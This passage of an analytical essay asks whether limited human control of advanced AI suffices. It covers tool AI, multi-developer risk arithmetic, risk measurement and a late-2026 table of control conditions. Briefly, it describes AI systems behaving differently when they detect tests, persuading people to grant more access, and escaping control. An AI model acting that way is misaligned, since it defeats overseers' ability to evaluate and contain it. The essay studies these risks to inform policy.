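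In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes limiting the gap by building only "tool AI", which could be very capable but would not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He considers the risks from such tools governable, like those of other powerful technologies. He thinks people can't control AI that has all three properties at superhuman levels, and that creating it would be an irreversible decision that humanity as a whole should make.

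Aguirre and Yampolskiy therefore agree about superintelligence, but Aguirre accepts partial control for less powerful systems. His position is more useful for policy because it identifies something people can safely build. But the boundary may be hard to maintain. A company could combine several tools into an agent with all three properties, and competitors would have a reason to do so.

### Every comparable system

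Control of one developer's AI is not enough if another developer's equally capable AI escapes. If five developers each create an independent 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.5% a year, or 22% over 50 years. The least careful developer can also account for most of the total risk. If four developers each create an annual risk of 0.1% and a fifth creates 2%, the total is about 2.4% a year. Even if the four careful developers eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 2%.

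This condition requires control only of systems that could cause a catastrophe, not of every chatbot. Defences could make it unnecessary if they could withstand an attack by an uncontrolled AI. Nobody has shown that they could, and some attacks may continue to take far fewer resources than the defence against them, so for now people should treat the condition as necessary.

### Measuring risk and using time

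If people couldn't measure their risk, they might still be safe, but they would have no good reason to believe they were. They also wouldn't know when a new model had made their safeguards inadequate.

Experience alone can't show that a risk is very low. If a type of system runs for n years in total without a failure, the true annual failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below the US limit for reactor core damage would take about 30,000 failure-free years of operation, for example 1,000 systems running for 30 years each. Showing that it is below Russell's limit would take about 300 million years.

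Reactor engineers get round this problem by measuring how often pumps, valves and other parts fail, then calculating how those failures could combine. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with stable failure rates. Unlike a valve, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

A firm limit on the harm an AI could cause can partly replace measuring its error rate. If a hospital's software agent can't change prescriptions or reach the backups, the hospital doesn't need to know exactly how often the agent makes mistakes. This works for systems with narrow access, but not for a general AI that could persuade people to give it more access, because nobody can list everything it might then do.

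Finally, people have to use the time that limited control gives them. A pause in which nobody improves safeguards, trains inspectors or studies alignment does not reduce the risk, which may grow as algorithms improve or copies of AI systems spread. The risk has to keep falling unless it is already tiny and people stop AI from becoming more capable.

### Which conditions hold in late 2026?

The public evidence supports only rough judgements.

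| Condition | Is it necessary? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can reverse errors | Yes, unless prevention is extremely reliable | Mostly holds. People contained the known incidents, but noticed some of them only after weeks |
| Stopping stays affordable | Yes | Mostly holds, though some organisations are cutting the staff they would need |
| The capability gap stays bounded | Yes, unless people can be sure the AI's motives are good | Not secured. Companies have proposed limits on capability, but none is binding |
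| The AI is not persistently hostile | Yes, unless the gap is small enough for people to contain it | Probably holds, but the evidence gets weaker as models learn to recognise tests |
| No comparable system escapes control | Yes, unless defences could withstand it | Not secured. Anyone with enough chips can run open-weight models that trail the leaders by months |
| People can measure the risk | Needed to justify relying on control, unless a firm limit on possible harm replaces it | Does not hold. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
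| People use the time to improve control | Yes, unless the risk is already tiny and capabilities stop growing | Partly holds. Companies have moved staff to safety work, but no law ties progress in AI to progress in control |

Limited control may be enough for most of today's systems, because the failures so far look like deviations. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because of what those models could not yet do. Today's safety therefore depends a good deal on a modest capability gap, which no government or agreement currently guarantees.

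Like safeguards, the conditions can fail together. If the gap grew quickly, people would find it harder to reverse errors, judge the AI's motives and measure the risk. They would probably also hand over more work to the AI, which would make stopping it more expensive. The four conditions that seem to hold at least partly today could therefore protect us much less than four independent ones would.
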